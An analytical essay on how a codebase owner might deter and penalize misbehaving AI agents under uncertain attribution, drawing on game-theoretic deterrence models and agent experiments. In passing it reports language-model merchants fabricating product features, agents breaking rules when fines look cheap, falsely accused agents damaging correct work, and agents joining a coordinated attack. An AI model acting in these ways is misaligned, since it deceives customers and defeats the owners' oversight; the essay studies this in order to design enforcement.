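In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) used GPT-4o agents to reproduce two experiments first run on people. In the first, an agent watched another player keep all of a $10 endowment and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Agents without distinct personas punished every time. When the researchers gave each agent its own background and personality, 64.8% punished if a later partner would find out, and 48.9% if the decision stayed private.

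The selfish player followed a script, so this experiment can't show whether punishment improves behaviour. It does point to a problem with enforcement. If ten copies of one model with the same instructions see the same evidence, they may all punish the same suspect, and a penalty that seemed proportionate from one punisher becomes ten times as large.

The second experiment did test a threat. Agents played a public-goods game in changing groups of four and could pass anonymous notes about each other to future partners. In one condition, they could also vote to exclude a player for a round. When the researchers added a step in which each agent considered how best to maximize its long-term earnings, the option to exclude raised contributions more than the notes alone did. Without that step, the option made no significant difference.

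Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found something similar in a simulated marketplace. Language-model merchants wrote their own product listings. When they had to compete, they made up product features in 63–80% of listings, despite being told to be honest. The researchers then introduced a reputation score that fell when customers complained, and a lower score reduced sales. Merchants fabricated much less when a drop in their score triggered a note asking them to reconsider what might have caused it. Just stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning.

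Whether a penalty deters a language-model agent may depend on a few sentences that its operator controls. The owner of a shared codebase can write the penalty into the rules, but usually can't make another company's agent consider it before acting.

### Newer models and small fines

The most detailed evidence on newer models comes from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026). They gave twelve models the role of a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental rule required certified suppliers for large purchases, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Some prompts also described a fine that the company would pay if an audit caught a violation.

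When the prompt only stated that the law required certification, ten of the models complied in every trial. Adding a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit reduced compliance in several of them. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 from 100% to 48%. Five models still complied every time. With a $7,200 fine and a "likely" audit, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%.

Breaking the rule saved $2,400, while the small fine had an expected cost of about $480 if "unlikely" means a 20% chance, as the researchers assumed. A model that only compared costs would therefore break the rule. But it would also break the rule when the prompt mentioned no fine, because breaking it would then be even cheaper. Okamoto and colleagues' explanation is that naming a fine turns a prohibition into a price. They compare it to a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents picked up their children late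 more often after the centres began fining them for it. If this carries over to the codebase, a small fine that the owner rarely enforces could work less well than a rule with no fine.

News of someone else's punishment had a large effect in the other direction. With a softer wording of the rule and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% when the prompt added that a peer company had been fined. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rose from 12% to 80%, while that of GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, barely changed.

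None of these experiments includes a model as capable as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger models may respond more to incentives. Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models that stopped cooperating in the last round of a game, when nobody could punish them afterwards. Teo's smaller models did not do this. If stronger models do respond more to incentives, they might be easier to deter with a credible penalty, but also quicker to exploit any gap in enforcement.

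### Agents that learn from penalties

Penalties change the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents through training. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) simulated groups of five of these agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same conflict of incentives as the donation game. Depending on the run, agents could use direct punishment (against their own partner), third-party punishment, or both.

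Each punishment took ten units of reward from the punisher and three from the target. With a bounty of seven units for punishing a defector, the punisher still lost three units, the agents never learned to punish, and no group came to cooperate. With a bounty of twelve, the punisher gained two units, and cooperation emerged under every form of punishment. Letting agents choose partners by reputation did not make up for the smaller bounty.

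Third-party punishment led to slightly more cooperation than direct punishment, but direct punishment led to a higher total reward. The difference in reward came from punishing cooperators. Groups with direct punishment at first punished cooperators so often that defection stayed common until about episode 350 of 2,000. They then learned to punish only defectors, and punished less as defections became rare. Groups with third-party punishment cooperated sooner but never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, which kept lowering their reward. An owner who measured only the defection rate would have chosen to use both kinds of punishment, which produced the most cooperation but the lowest total reward.

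The simulation paid the bounty based on who had actually defected. An owner who relies on a log, which can be wrong, would sometimes pay agents for punishing an innocent one.

### Can a penalty follow an agent that keeps changing?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation can't discipline language-model agents. They list eight things a reputation system needs. The party with the reputation must persist over time, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly and remember what happened. Others must be able to observe its behaviour and learn from its punishment. Sanctions must leave it worse off, and a new identity must be hard to get.

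An agent, they argue, is only a combination of a model, a prompt, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of these while keeping the name. An operator could build a good record with a careful model and then switch to a reckless one, abandon a name with a bad record, or copy a trusted agent and alter the copy. On this view, deterrence fails because the model's weights are fixed and its context gets wiped, so the agent retains nothing from the punishment, and exclusion fails because the operator can start an identical copy within seconds.

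Hu and colleagues' claim about deterrence seems too strong. The models in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment had no memory of paying a fine, and many of them still changed their choices because of a sentence in the prompt. To be deterred by a punishment it anticipates, an agent needs the right information when it decides, and an operator can supply that information in every session. Hu and colleagues also hold that agents can't learn from each other's punishments because each works in its own context, but Grok's jump from 8% to 92% is hard to reconcile with that. Part of the objection remains, because someone has to supply the information, and an operator who profits from the defections has little reason to.

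Whether exclusion works depends on what the owner excludes. Blocking one account is useless if the operator can open another, or if the agent can, as in AISI's exercise. If the codebase admits only agents with a credential from one of the ten companies, the owner can revoke a company's credential to keep out every copy that company might start. This also excludes the company's innocent agents.

Hu and colleagues accept that penalizing the operator works where the operator is identifiable, as with most of today's commercial services. They expect it to work less well as agents hire other agents, because the person who ends up responsible may have had little control, and some agents may eventually have no owner. One proposal they discuss is the "A-corp", a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, which it could then lose as a penalty.

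A deposit is a simpler way to give an operator something to lose. Suppose a company would gain 5 units if its agent defected, but forfeits its deposit whenever that agent is named in the log. With the error rates from the worked case, an agent that defects is named 72% of the time (90% × 80%). An agent that behaves in a clean round is still named 0.5% of the time. Defecting therefore raises the chance of losing the deposit by 71.5 percentage points, so the deposit has to be worth about 7 units to make defecting unprofitable.

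Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but object that the operator can still change everything behind an agent's name. Such changes are a serious problem for anyone using the agent's record to predict its behaviour. They matter less for deterrence, because the operator can lose its deposit whichever model it runs.

They would rather constrain and monitor agents as they act. One proposal is to tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. This would stop an operator from swapping in a reckless model while keeping the agent's good reputation. But on its own, it would also let an operator clear a bad record by editing the prompt, so penalties would still have to stay with the operator.

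### A test before relying on a penalty

Since the results vary so much between models and prompts, an owner should test a penalty on the agents it is meant for. The owner should run the test in a copy of the codebase where they can record every action and know which agents really defected. The task should be one on which the agents defect fairly often without the penalty, because otherwise there is little defection to reduce.

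1. Run the agents without any penalty and count the defections.
2. Run the same agents on the same tasks, and penalize each one that defects.
3. Run them again with the same number and size of penalties, but aimed at agents that did not defect.

If defections are no lower in the second run than in the first, the penalty doesn't deter these agents. If they fall equally in the second and third runs, the agents may be reacting to the disruption or to the reminder of the rule, so the owner can't conclude that targeting the penalties caused the drop. Yang and colleagues used a similar check, giving some merchants a placebo note at the same times as the real one. If defections rise in the third run, mistaken penalties make behaviour worse, and the owner should add a run in which the penalties are wrong as often as the real log is.

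Everything else in the prompt has to stay the same. In one of Bin Tareaf's other games, listing the two options in the opposite order cut a model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The tasks should also include ordinary pressures such as deadlines. With the softer wording and the small fine, an urgent request brought all twelve of Okamoto and colleagues' models down to 9% compliance or less. Each condition also needs enough runs. With 25 runs, a defection rate near 50% is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and halving that uncertainty takes about 100 runs.

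The owner should count useful work along with defections, since an agent that stops contributing will also stop defecting. The owner should test exclusion separately by removing an agent, letting its operator respond, and seeing whether the same configuration comes back under another name.

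## Deciding how certain to be before punishing

Suppose the codebase's owner has tested suspension on the ten agents and found that it reduces defections. The log then lists agent A as the culprit in a new incident. The probability that A is guilty is 53%, though the owner might assume it is 80% because the log lists the right agent in 80% of the defections it registers. Whether 53% is enough to justify suspending A depends on how much harm a wrongful suspension would do and how the agents respond to the owner's policy.

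### The probability of guilt in the worked case

In 1,000 rounds, 100 contain a defection. The log records 90 of these, attributing 72 to the culprit and 18 to an innocent agent. It also falsely records a defection in 45 of the 900 rounds without one. Of the log's 135 entries, 72 therefore identify a guilty agent, or 53%.

The same calculation works for one agent in one round. Each agent defects in 1% of rounds, and A's name can end up in the log in three ways.

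| Why the log names A | Calculation | Probability per round |
|---|---|---|
| A defected, and the log named the culprit | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.0072 |
| Another agent defected, and the log named A | 0.09 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 1/9 | 0.0018 |
| Nobody defected | 0.9 × 0.05 × 1/10 | 0.0045 |

The probability of guilt is the first row divided by the total: 0.0072 / (0.0072 + 0.0018 + 0.0045) = 53%.

False alarms account for 71% of the cases in which the log lists an innocent agent as the defector, because clean rounds are nine times as common as rounds with a defection. Without false alarms, the probability that a listed agent is guilty would be 80%. Without misidentifications, it would be 67%. If the log recorded every defection but kept its other faults, it would be only 55%. An owner with money to spend on a better log should probably start with the false alarms, even though the false alarm rate is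 only 5% and the misidentification rate is 20%.

The table also shows that after an entry naming A, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody defected. There is a 13% chance that one of the other nine agents defected, or about 1.5% for each, which matters for anyone considering a penalty on all ten.

All these figures depend on how common defection is. If defection occurred in 1 round in 20 instead of 1 in 10, the probability of guilt given the same log entry would be 39%.

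### From a probability to a threshold

If a wrongful suspension harms the owner L times as much as a rightful one helps, suspending does more good than harm on average when the probability of guilt is above L/(1 + L). If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the evidence against A barely exceeds it.

Legal tradition requires much more certainty. William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) quotes other ratios, from five guilty people per innocent person (the judge Benjamin Cardozo, citing Lord Hale) to a hundred (Benjamin Franklin). These imply thresholds of 83% and 99%. In the worked case, a single log entry doesn't provide enough certainty to meet any of these thresholds.

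Courts have mostly refused to express the required certainty as a number. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) recounts a 1983 case, McCullough v. State, in which a trial judge told the jury that "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed, holding that the concept is inherently qualitative. An owner who automates suspensions can't really avoid setting a threshold, since any rule for when to suspend implies one. The owner can't get that threshold from probability theory. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) argues that, for legal standards in general, the theory can describe what a standard leads to, but choosing the standard is a matter of policy.

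The gatecrasher paradox is a well-known objection to any such threshold. In the version given in *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017), a thousand fans enter a stadium and 999 of them don't pay. A fan picked at random is 99.9% likely to be guilty, yet it seems wrong to convict anyone on that basis alone.

One reason to agree is deterrence. A penalty based only on what the crowd did applies equally to fans who paid and fans who didn't, so it gives nobody a reason to pay. Likewise, if the owner suspended an agent only because most agents running on its model defect, that agent would have nothing to gain by behaving. Punishment based on a piece of evidence can deter an agent from defecting only if that evidence is more likely when the agent defects than when it doesn't.

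### The 2020 deterrence model

Baliga and colleagues built this idea into a model of cyberattacks between states. One defender faces n potential attackers. With probability γ, one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then observes a signal s, which stands for all the evidence about the event. One possible signal is that nothing unusual happened. In the codebase, the owner is the defender, a defection is an attack, and the signals are "no entry" and the ten names the log can list.

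The payoffs are as follows.

- Attacker i gains xᵢ by attacking, an amount only it knows, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it.
- The defender loses K when someone attacks.
- By retaliating against attacker i, the defender gains yᵢ if i is guilty and yᵢ − 1 if i is innocent. K is always larger than yᵢ, so the defender would rather avoid an attack than avenge one.

Let pᵢ be the probability that attacker i attacks when it has the opportunity. Let πᵢ(s) be the probability of signal s if i attacked, and π₀(s) the probability of s if nobody did. The probability that i is guilty, given s, is

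βᵢ(s) = γ pᵢ πᵢ(s) / [ n π₀(s) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ (πⱼ(s) − π₀(s)) ]

The numerator covers the cases where i attacked and produced the signal, and the denominator covers every way the signal can arise. The worked case fits this formula with n = 10, γ = 1 and every pᵢ = 0.1. The probability of an entry naming A is 0.72 if A defected, 0.02 if a particular other agent did, and 0.005 if nobody did. The formula gives 0.072/0.135, or 53%, as before.

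The defender retaliates against i only if the benefit of retaliating, yᵢ, exceeds the probability that i is innocent, 1 − βᵢ(s). For A, that probability is 47%. This is the same kind of threshold as before, with yᵢ as the gain from punishing a culprit and 1 − yᵢ as the net loss from punishing an innocent agent.

An attacker compares its gain with the increase in its risk of retaliation, as in the calculation of the deposit in the previous section.

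### How one aggressive agent gives cover to the others

Suppose the owner requires a probability of guilt above 50%, and agent B starts defecting at every opportunity, which raises its defection rate from 1% of rounds to 10%. For a log entry against B, the probability of guilt is now 92%. For an entry against A, it falls from 53% to 48%, because B's defections now cause more mistaken entries against A. The owner therefore stops suspending A and the other eight agents, so all nine can defect without risk.

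The model's central result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others become less suspect, so all of them attack more. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) gives Baliga's example: if the United States tends to blame Russia, it becomes safer for China or even France to hack the United States. In the codebase, the shift is only five percentage points because agents are seldom mistaken for one another in the log. It still changes the owner's decision because the evidence against A was barely sufficient before the shift.

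This process might seem likely to continue until every agent defects at every opportunity. Many models of crime waves do have both a peaceful and a lawless equilibrium (an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour). In those models, more crime leaves fewer police to deal with each crime, which makes further crime less risky.

Suspicion, by contrast, depends on how often each agent defects relative to the others and to false alarms. If all ten agents doubled their defection rate, no agent would look more suspect relative to the others, but false alarms would make up a smaller share of the entries, so the probability of guilt would rise from 53% to 65%. If all ten defected at every opportunity, the probability would reach 80%, and the owner would be suspending agents again.

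Baliga and colleagues prove that their model always has exactly one equilibrium. Suppose there were two, and consider the attacker whose attack rate increases by the largest factor from the first to the second. In the second, that attacker is at least as suspect after every signal as it was in the first, so it faces at least as much retaliation. It therefore has no reason to attack more, which contradicts the assumption. The model thus gives a single prediction for each log design.

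The result is also a reason not to watch only the agent with the worst record. If the owner blamed B for everything, the other nine could defect without being punished. In the model's equilibrium, attackers with more to gain attack more often, but when the evidence is equally informative about every attacker, the greater suspicion they face narrows the difference in attack rates.

### When better attribution helps and when it backfires

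Four kinds of improvement never increase attacks in the model, and usually reduce them:

- reducing false alarms;
- detecting more of an attacker's attacks, if the new detections produce only evidence that never leads to retaliation against anyone else;
- detecting more attacks while identifying culprits as accurately as before;
- failing to detect an attack at all, where the defender would otherwise have detected it but lacked the evidence to punish the culprit.

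An entry too weak to get the culprit punished still makes the evidence against everyone else less clear, so the owner is better off without it.

Other improvements can backfire. One example in the paper has two attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and a defender, Iran. Here the attackers are agents A and B, and the defender is the codebase's owner, who suspends an agent only if the probability that it is guilty is above 75%. The log has two kinds of entry, X and Y, and no false alarms.

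| Culprit | No entry | Entry X | Entry Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the old log | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A, with the new log | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B, with either log | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When agent A defects, it gains 1 with 80% probability and 1/2 otherwise. When agent B defects, it gains 1 with 50% probability and 1/4 otherwise. Each agent loses 1 when suspended.

With the old log, the owner suspends A after entry X and B after entry Y. Defecting carries a 2/3 risk of suspension for A and a 1/3 risk for B, so each defects only when it would gain 1. If each gets 30 opportunities, A defects 24 times (a rate of 4/5) and B defects 15 times (a rate of 1/2). Entry X comes from A 16 times and from B 5 times, so the probability that A is guilty after entry X is 76%, just enough to suspend A. Entry Y always comes from B.

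The new log catches all of A's defections, but the ones it used to miss now produce the same entry, Y, as some of B's. Entry Y comes from A 8 times and from B 5 times, so the owner can no longer suspend anyone after it. B is no longer at risk of suspension and defects in all 30 of its opportunities. This adds 5 more X entries from B, and A's probability of guilt after entry X falls to 62%. The owner stops acting on X as well, and A also starts defecting every time. That raises A's probability of guilt after entry X to only 67%, so the suspensions don't resume. Although the new log misses fewer defections, it has raised A's defection rate from 4/5 to 1 and B's from 1/2 to 1.

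The second example has one agent and no misidentification. The agent can always defect. It gains 1/3 if it does and loses 1 if it is suspended. An entry appears in the log after 3/4 of defections and after 1/4 of rounds without a defection. The owner suspends the agent only if it is at least 50% likely to be guilty.

If the owner suspended the agent after every entry, defecting would add 1/2 to the agent's risk of suspension, more than the 1/3 it gains, so it would never defect. But then every entry would be a false alarm, and the owner would have no reason to suspend the agent. In the only stable outcome, the agent defects 1/4 of the time, which makes the owner indifferent between suspending it and not. Over 48 rounds, 12 defections produce 9 entries and 36 clean rounds produce another 9. The owner suspends the agent after two-thirds of entries, which makes the agent indifferent between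 defecting and not.

The owner then finds a way to get conclusive proof of 1/4 of defections, perhaps by searching transcripts. Of the rest, 1/2 of all defections still produce only the ordinary entry and 1/4 leave no trace. Punishing only on proof doesn't deter the agent, because proof adds only 1/4 to the agent's risk of punishment. But an ordinary entry is now weaker evidence, since a real defection might have left proof instead. At the old defection rate, 48 rounds would produce 6 ordinary entries from defections and 9 from clean rounds, so the probability of guilt given an ordinary entry would be only 40%. The owner would stop acting on these entries, and the agent would defect more. The new balance is a defection rate of 1/3, where 16 defections and 32 clean rounds each produce 8 ordinary entries. The defection rate has risen from 1/4 to 1/3 even though the owner has strictly better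 information.

Baliga and colleagues conclude that pursuing too much certainty is usually a mistake, but most owners would not need to go that far. The harm comes from dismissing the ordinary entries once better evidence exists, and an owner could decide in advance not to dismiss them.

### Harsher and milder penalties

The required certainty also depends on the penalty. In the model, giving the defender an additional penalty never leads to more attacks if it hurts attackers at least as much as the existing one, but a milder penalty can. An unsure defender will be tempted to use the milder penalty where it would otherwise have used the harsher one, and attackers will anticipate this. An owner who introduces warnings alongside suspensions could therefore get more defections, even though a warning does less harm to an innocent agent.

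The model doesn't include the alternative of taking away the culprit's gain. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models a coalition of states whose attacker receives a benefit B only if it escapes retaliation, and otherwise suffers a loss C. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below B/(B + C). In the codebase, with a 72% chance of being caught and a gain of 5 units, a penalty of about 2 units would be enough to deter the agent, compared with 7 when it keeps its gain. An owner who can restore the deleted module and remove the culprit's own change may therefore be able to use a small penalty, which also does less harm when it falls on an innocent agent.

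### Committing to a policy in advance

An owner who decides every case on the evidence has a problem once the penalty starts to deter defections. Suppose suspensions reduce defections from 100 to 20 per 1,000 rounds. The log still contains 49 false alarms, and only about 14 of its 67 entries identify a guilty agent, so the probability of guilt has dropped to 21%. An owner who requires 50% would now stop suspending agents, and they would have no reason to keep behaving.

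Commitment means choosing a policy beforehand and applying it even when the owner would rather not. If the owner keeps suspending every agent named in the log, 79% of suspensions will be of innocent agents, compared with 47% before. But wrongful suspensions per 1,000 rounds will fall from 63 to about 53, and there will be 80 fewer defections. This policy would exceed a limit on the share of penalties that are wrongful, but might meet a limit on their number. It isn't obvious whether an owner should care about the share or the number, though an innocent agent's operator would presumably care about the number.

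Baliga and colleagues prove that when the defender commits in advance to the best possible retaliation policy, no attacker attacks more often than it would without that commitment. For each attacker, there is at least one signal after which the defender retaliates at least as much as it would have without committing. After other signals, the best policy can mean less retaliation.

Their example has one attacker, which gets an opportunity in half of all rounds.

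| | No evidence | Ambiguous evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an attack | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Without an attack | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The attacker's gain is equally likely to be 1/4 or 1, and the defender's benefit from retaliating is equally likely to be 1/5 or 3/5. Without commitment, the attacker attacks at every opportunity, and the defender retaliates half the time after either ambiguous or strong evidence. Retaliating after ambiguous evidence does not deter attacks, because that evidence is equally likely whether or not there was an attack. The defender retaliates anyway because attacks are so frequent that the attacker is 50% likely to be guilty.

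With commitment, the defender retaliates 3/4 of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. This raises the added risk of attacking from 1/6 to 1/4, just enough to deter the attacker when its gain is 1/4. Attacks fall from half of all rounds to a quarter. (The paper gives the new rate as 1/4 per opportunity, which seems to be a slip, since nothing in this example can deter the attacker when it would gain 1.) The probability of guilt after ambiguous evidence is now only 25%, so retaliating would usually punish an innocent party.

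More generally, the added retaliation should follow the most informative evidence and target the attackers it is most likely to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. In Kellogg Insight, Baliga similarly advises responding forcefully once the evidence meets the standard of proof and considering restraint when the evidence is noisy, because others can exploit a policy of always hitting back.

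A threat works as a commitment only if others believe it. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a defender who can send signals about its ability to retaliate. In some equilibria the signals deter the attacker, but in another they lure it into attacking more. Besides announcing a policy, the owner of a codebase can write it as a program that suspends agents automatically and let the agents' operators read the code.

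Yang and colleagues tested a committed policy of this kind on language-model sellers. Their marketplace could not verify product claims and relied on customer complaints, some of them mistaken. It estimated the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, and lowered a seller's reputation only for complaints clearly above that rate. Honest sellers kept all their sales. Without this allowance, they kept only 89%.

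The researchers calculated that a perfectly rational merchant could exploit the allowance by lying just enough to stay below the limit. But the language models they told to try this lied far too much and lost reputation.

The codebase's owner could make a similar allowance by acting only on repeated entries in the log. An agent that never defects will appear in the log about 0.6 times per 100 rounds, while one that defects ten times in those rounds will appear about 8 times. If the owner suspends an agent at its third entry in 100 rounds, about 3% of innocent agents will be suspended, along with nearly every agent that defects ten times. An agent could still defect occasionally without being suspended. The calculation also assumes that the log's errors are independent. If the log persistently confuses A with B, a third entry naming A may add very little evidence against A.

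### How people punish when they are unsure

Unlike the model's defender, people often retaliate without enough evidence. Grechenig and colleagues had 192 participants play the same public-goods game that Teo later gave to language models, but the information about others' contributions was accurate 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and was otherwise a random number. The researchers expected less punishment as the information got worse.

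| | Always accurate | 90% accurate | 50% accurate | 50% accurate, no punishment allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often players punished, per chance to do so | 12.8% | 17.5% | 25.2% | – |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 11.3 | 8.8 |

Players punished about twice as often when half the information was wrong as when all of it was right, although each punishment was slightly milder. Punishment also depended less on what the target appeared to have done. After being punished, players who had contributed less than average gave more, but those who had contributed at least the average gave less, whatever the quality of the information.

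With 50% accuracy, players earned an average of 31.2 per round when they could punish. Without punishment, their contributions imply earnings of about 35.3. The option to punish raised contributions slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount, and its cost outweighed the benefit. Even with 90% accuracy, the group did no better overall than without punishment. Grechenig and colleagues suggest that when information is poor, it may be best to prevent people from punishing at all, for example through a high standard of proof.

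Uncertainty about the size of a penalty can do similar damage. In *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2021), 320 participants always knew what others had contributed, and each unit spent on punishment imposed an average fine of 3. Average earnings were 10.1 per round when the fine was fixed, but 5.6 when it varied randomly from 0 to 6. With the random fine, players contributed less, punished more, and spent about twice as much punishing people who had contributed more than they had. Automated systems can avoid this source of uncertainty by keeping the penalty the same size every time.

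People who are not victims may be more careful. Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, ran an experiment in which one participant could take from another and a third decided whether to punish. Those deciding on punishment responded to the quality of the evidence. They did not demand better evidence when the sanction was larger, although a model that accounts for the harm from mistakes predicts that they would. Potential takers responded strongly to the chance of punishment, but not to its size.

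Larger fines may not make up for weak attribution. Sousa (2010) found that sanctions failed to raise cooperation in a public-goods game when enforcement was unlikely and free riders often escaped punishment.

### Language models as judges

If an owner lets a language model decide whom to suspend, the model's judgement may differ from the formula's. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that, in a simulated trial with a prosecution and a defence, large models' estimates of guilt correlated moderately with the correct probabilities. All the models deviated from those probabilities in predictable ways, even when prompted to follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

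The way a case is written up can also affect the judgment. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found that systems for predicting court verdicts were substantially biased towards "guilty". It attributes this to the case descriptions, which come from prosecutors trying to establish guilt. Adding an agent that searched the description for reasonable doubt counteracted the bias. An incident report by the agent whose module disappeared would probably have the same slant. Since the worked case needs only a few multiplications, the owner could calculate the probability with ordinary code and use a language model to look for evidence missing from the log.

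### The model's assumptions and AI agents

Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers weigh their gain against the expected penalty and so attack a more aggressive defender less often. Some language models don't behave this way. When Okamoto and colleagues described the environmental rule without commanding the agent to follow it, mentioning an unlikely $2,400 fine cut Kimi K2.5's compliance from 93% to 40% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 71% to 20%. When they phrased the rule as a command, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick complied at least 90% of the time at every level of enforcement. Teo's agents also departed from the assumption, contributing slightly less when punishment was possible.

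The attackers must also know how good the defender's evidence is. An owner who improves the log without telling anyone would avoid both ways better evidence can backfire, at least until the agents or their operators noticed. But an agent that doesn't know about the log won't be deterred by it.

In the model, at most one attacker can act at a time, and attackers don't affect each other's payoffs. This is a reasonable approximation for ten companies' agents working on separate tasks, but it clearly doesn't hold for the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, which shared techniques and divided up the work. The basic model also leaves out attackers that imitate each other, but Baliga and colleagues cover them in an extension.

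The result that an aggressive agent draws suspicion away from others assumes that only one agent has changed. If all ten agents run on the same model and B suddenly starts defecting, a recent update may have changed the others too. B's defections should then make the owner more suspicious of A, not less. So the result seems most relevant to agents that run on different models or have different instructions.

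Finally, the model treats the defender's loss from punishing an innocent party as fixed. With AI agents, that loss may depend on how the accused agent reacts. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which falsely accused agents damaged work they had done correctly in up to 60% of runs. An owner may therefore need more certainty even to accuse an agent than the loss from suspending it would suggest.

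## Choosing between a suspect and a whole group

When agent A's name appears in the log, there is a 47% chance that A is innocent. The codebase's owner can avoid picking a suspect by penalizing all ten agents after any log entry. If an agent did defect, this penalty is sure to reach it, but it also falls on nine innocent agents.

### The two policies in the worked case

For each policy, the table shows how much defecting raises an agent's risk of a penalty and how many innocent agents the penalties hit.

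| | Penalize the named agent | Penalize all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a penalty after defecting | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 |
| Risk of a penalty in a clean round | 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005 | 0.05 |
| **Risk added by defecting** | **0.715** | **0.85** |
| Innocents hit after real defections, per round | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 9 = 0.81 |
| Innocents hit after false alarms, per round | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 |
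| **Innocents hit in total, per round** | **0.063** | **1.26** |

Penalizing everyone instead of only the named agent strengthens deterrence by about a fifth but punishes 20 times as many innocent agents. The owner could then make the penalty smaller. If an agent gains 5 units by defecting, a penalty of 5.9 units on everyone is enough to deter it, compared with 7 units on the named agent alone. But innocent agents would still lose 7.4 units per round in total, compared with 0.44 when only the named agent is penalized.

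These figures apply when agents keep defecting in one round out of ten. If either penalty stopped defection completely, only false alarms would remain, and the group policy would penalize 0.5 innocent agents per round, compared with 0.05 for the single-suspect policy.

The group policy looks better when the log is bad at identifying culprits. If the log still registered 90% of defections but named an agent at random, defecting would raise an agent's risk of being named by only 0.085, and the owner would need a penalty of 59 units to deter it. A company might not have that much at stake, while a penalty of 5.9 units on each of the ten agents would deter just as well. The expected loss to innocent agents is 7.4 units per round either way. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski and Han, 2021) quotes a similar point made by the legal scholar Daryl Levinson in 2003, that in a close-knit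 group the incentives are the same whether a sanction falls on one random member or on everyone equally.

The 0.85 also depends on the owner judging every round separately. Suppose the owner instead reviews the log every ten rounds and penalizes everybody once if it contains any entry. Even if A never defects, there is a 70% chance that the first nine rounds will produce an entry, in which case a defection by A in the tenth adds no further penalty. Defecting once therefore raises A's probability of being penalized by only 0.25, compared with 0.68 if the owner counts only entries that name A. With more agents or a longer period, a group penalty becomes nearly certain whatever A does.

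### The case for group penalties

Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of teams shows how a penalty can work when nobody knows who was at fault. An employer sees what a team produces but not who contributed. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) describes his solution, in which the employer sets a target and every member loses out if the team misses it. Suppose each of the ten agents can save one unit of computing time by skipping a check, and a single skipped check breaks the software. If the owner fines every agent two units whenever the software breaks, an agent that expects the other nine to run their checks will run its own.

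But if an agent expects another agent to skip a check, its own check is wasted, and it may as well skip too. Group penalties can therefore sustain universal cooperation or universal defection, depending on what the agents expect of each other.

Group penalties also give members a reason to police one another. Levinson argued that an authority might punish a group's members simply because they are well placed to spot and control the culprit. Chapkovski and Han mention the Grameen Bank, where borrowers in a group guarantee each other's loans and so have a reason to influence one another's behavior.

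In the worked case, penalizing the whole group gives agents a large incentive to prevent each other's defections. With a penalty of 5.9 units on everyone, each defection reduces every other agent's expected payoff by 5 units, so an agent would give up as much as 5 units to prevent one. With a penalty of 7 units on only the agent identified from the log, another agent's defection reduces a bystander's expected payoff by about 0.1 units, because there is a small chance that the bystander is identified by mistake. Unless the defector is destroying the bystander's own work, the bystander has almost no reason to intervene.

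Policing could also help groups deal with each other. Rauhut and Chapkovski (2017) cite James Fearon and David Laitin's 1996 work on cooperation between ethnic groups for the idea that punishing a random member of a group can improve cooperation between groups. In Fearon and Laitin's model, outsiders can tell which group a person belongs to but not which person cheated them. They can refuse to deal with the whole group for a while, or ignore the offence and leave the group to punish its own member. The threat of a boycott makes it worthwhile for the group to punish the cheater. Similarly, a company could find out which of its AI agents caused damage and disable it, so that other companies can keep working with the rest.

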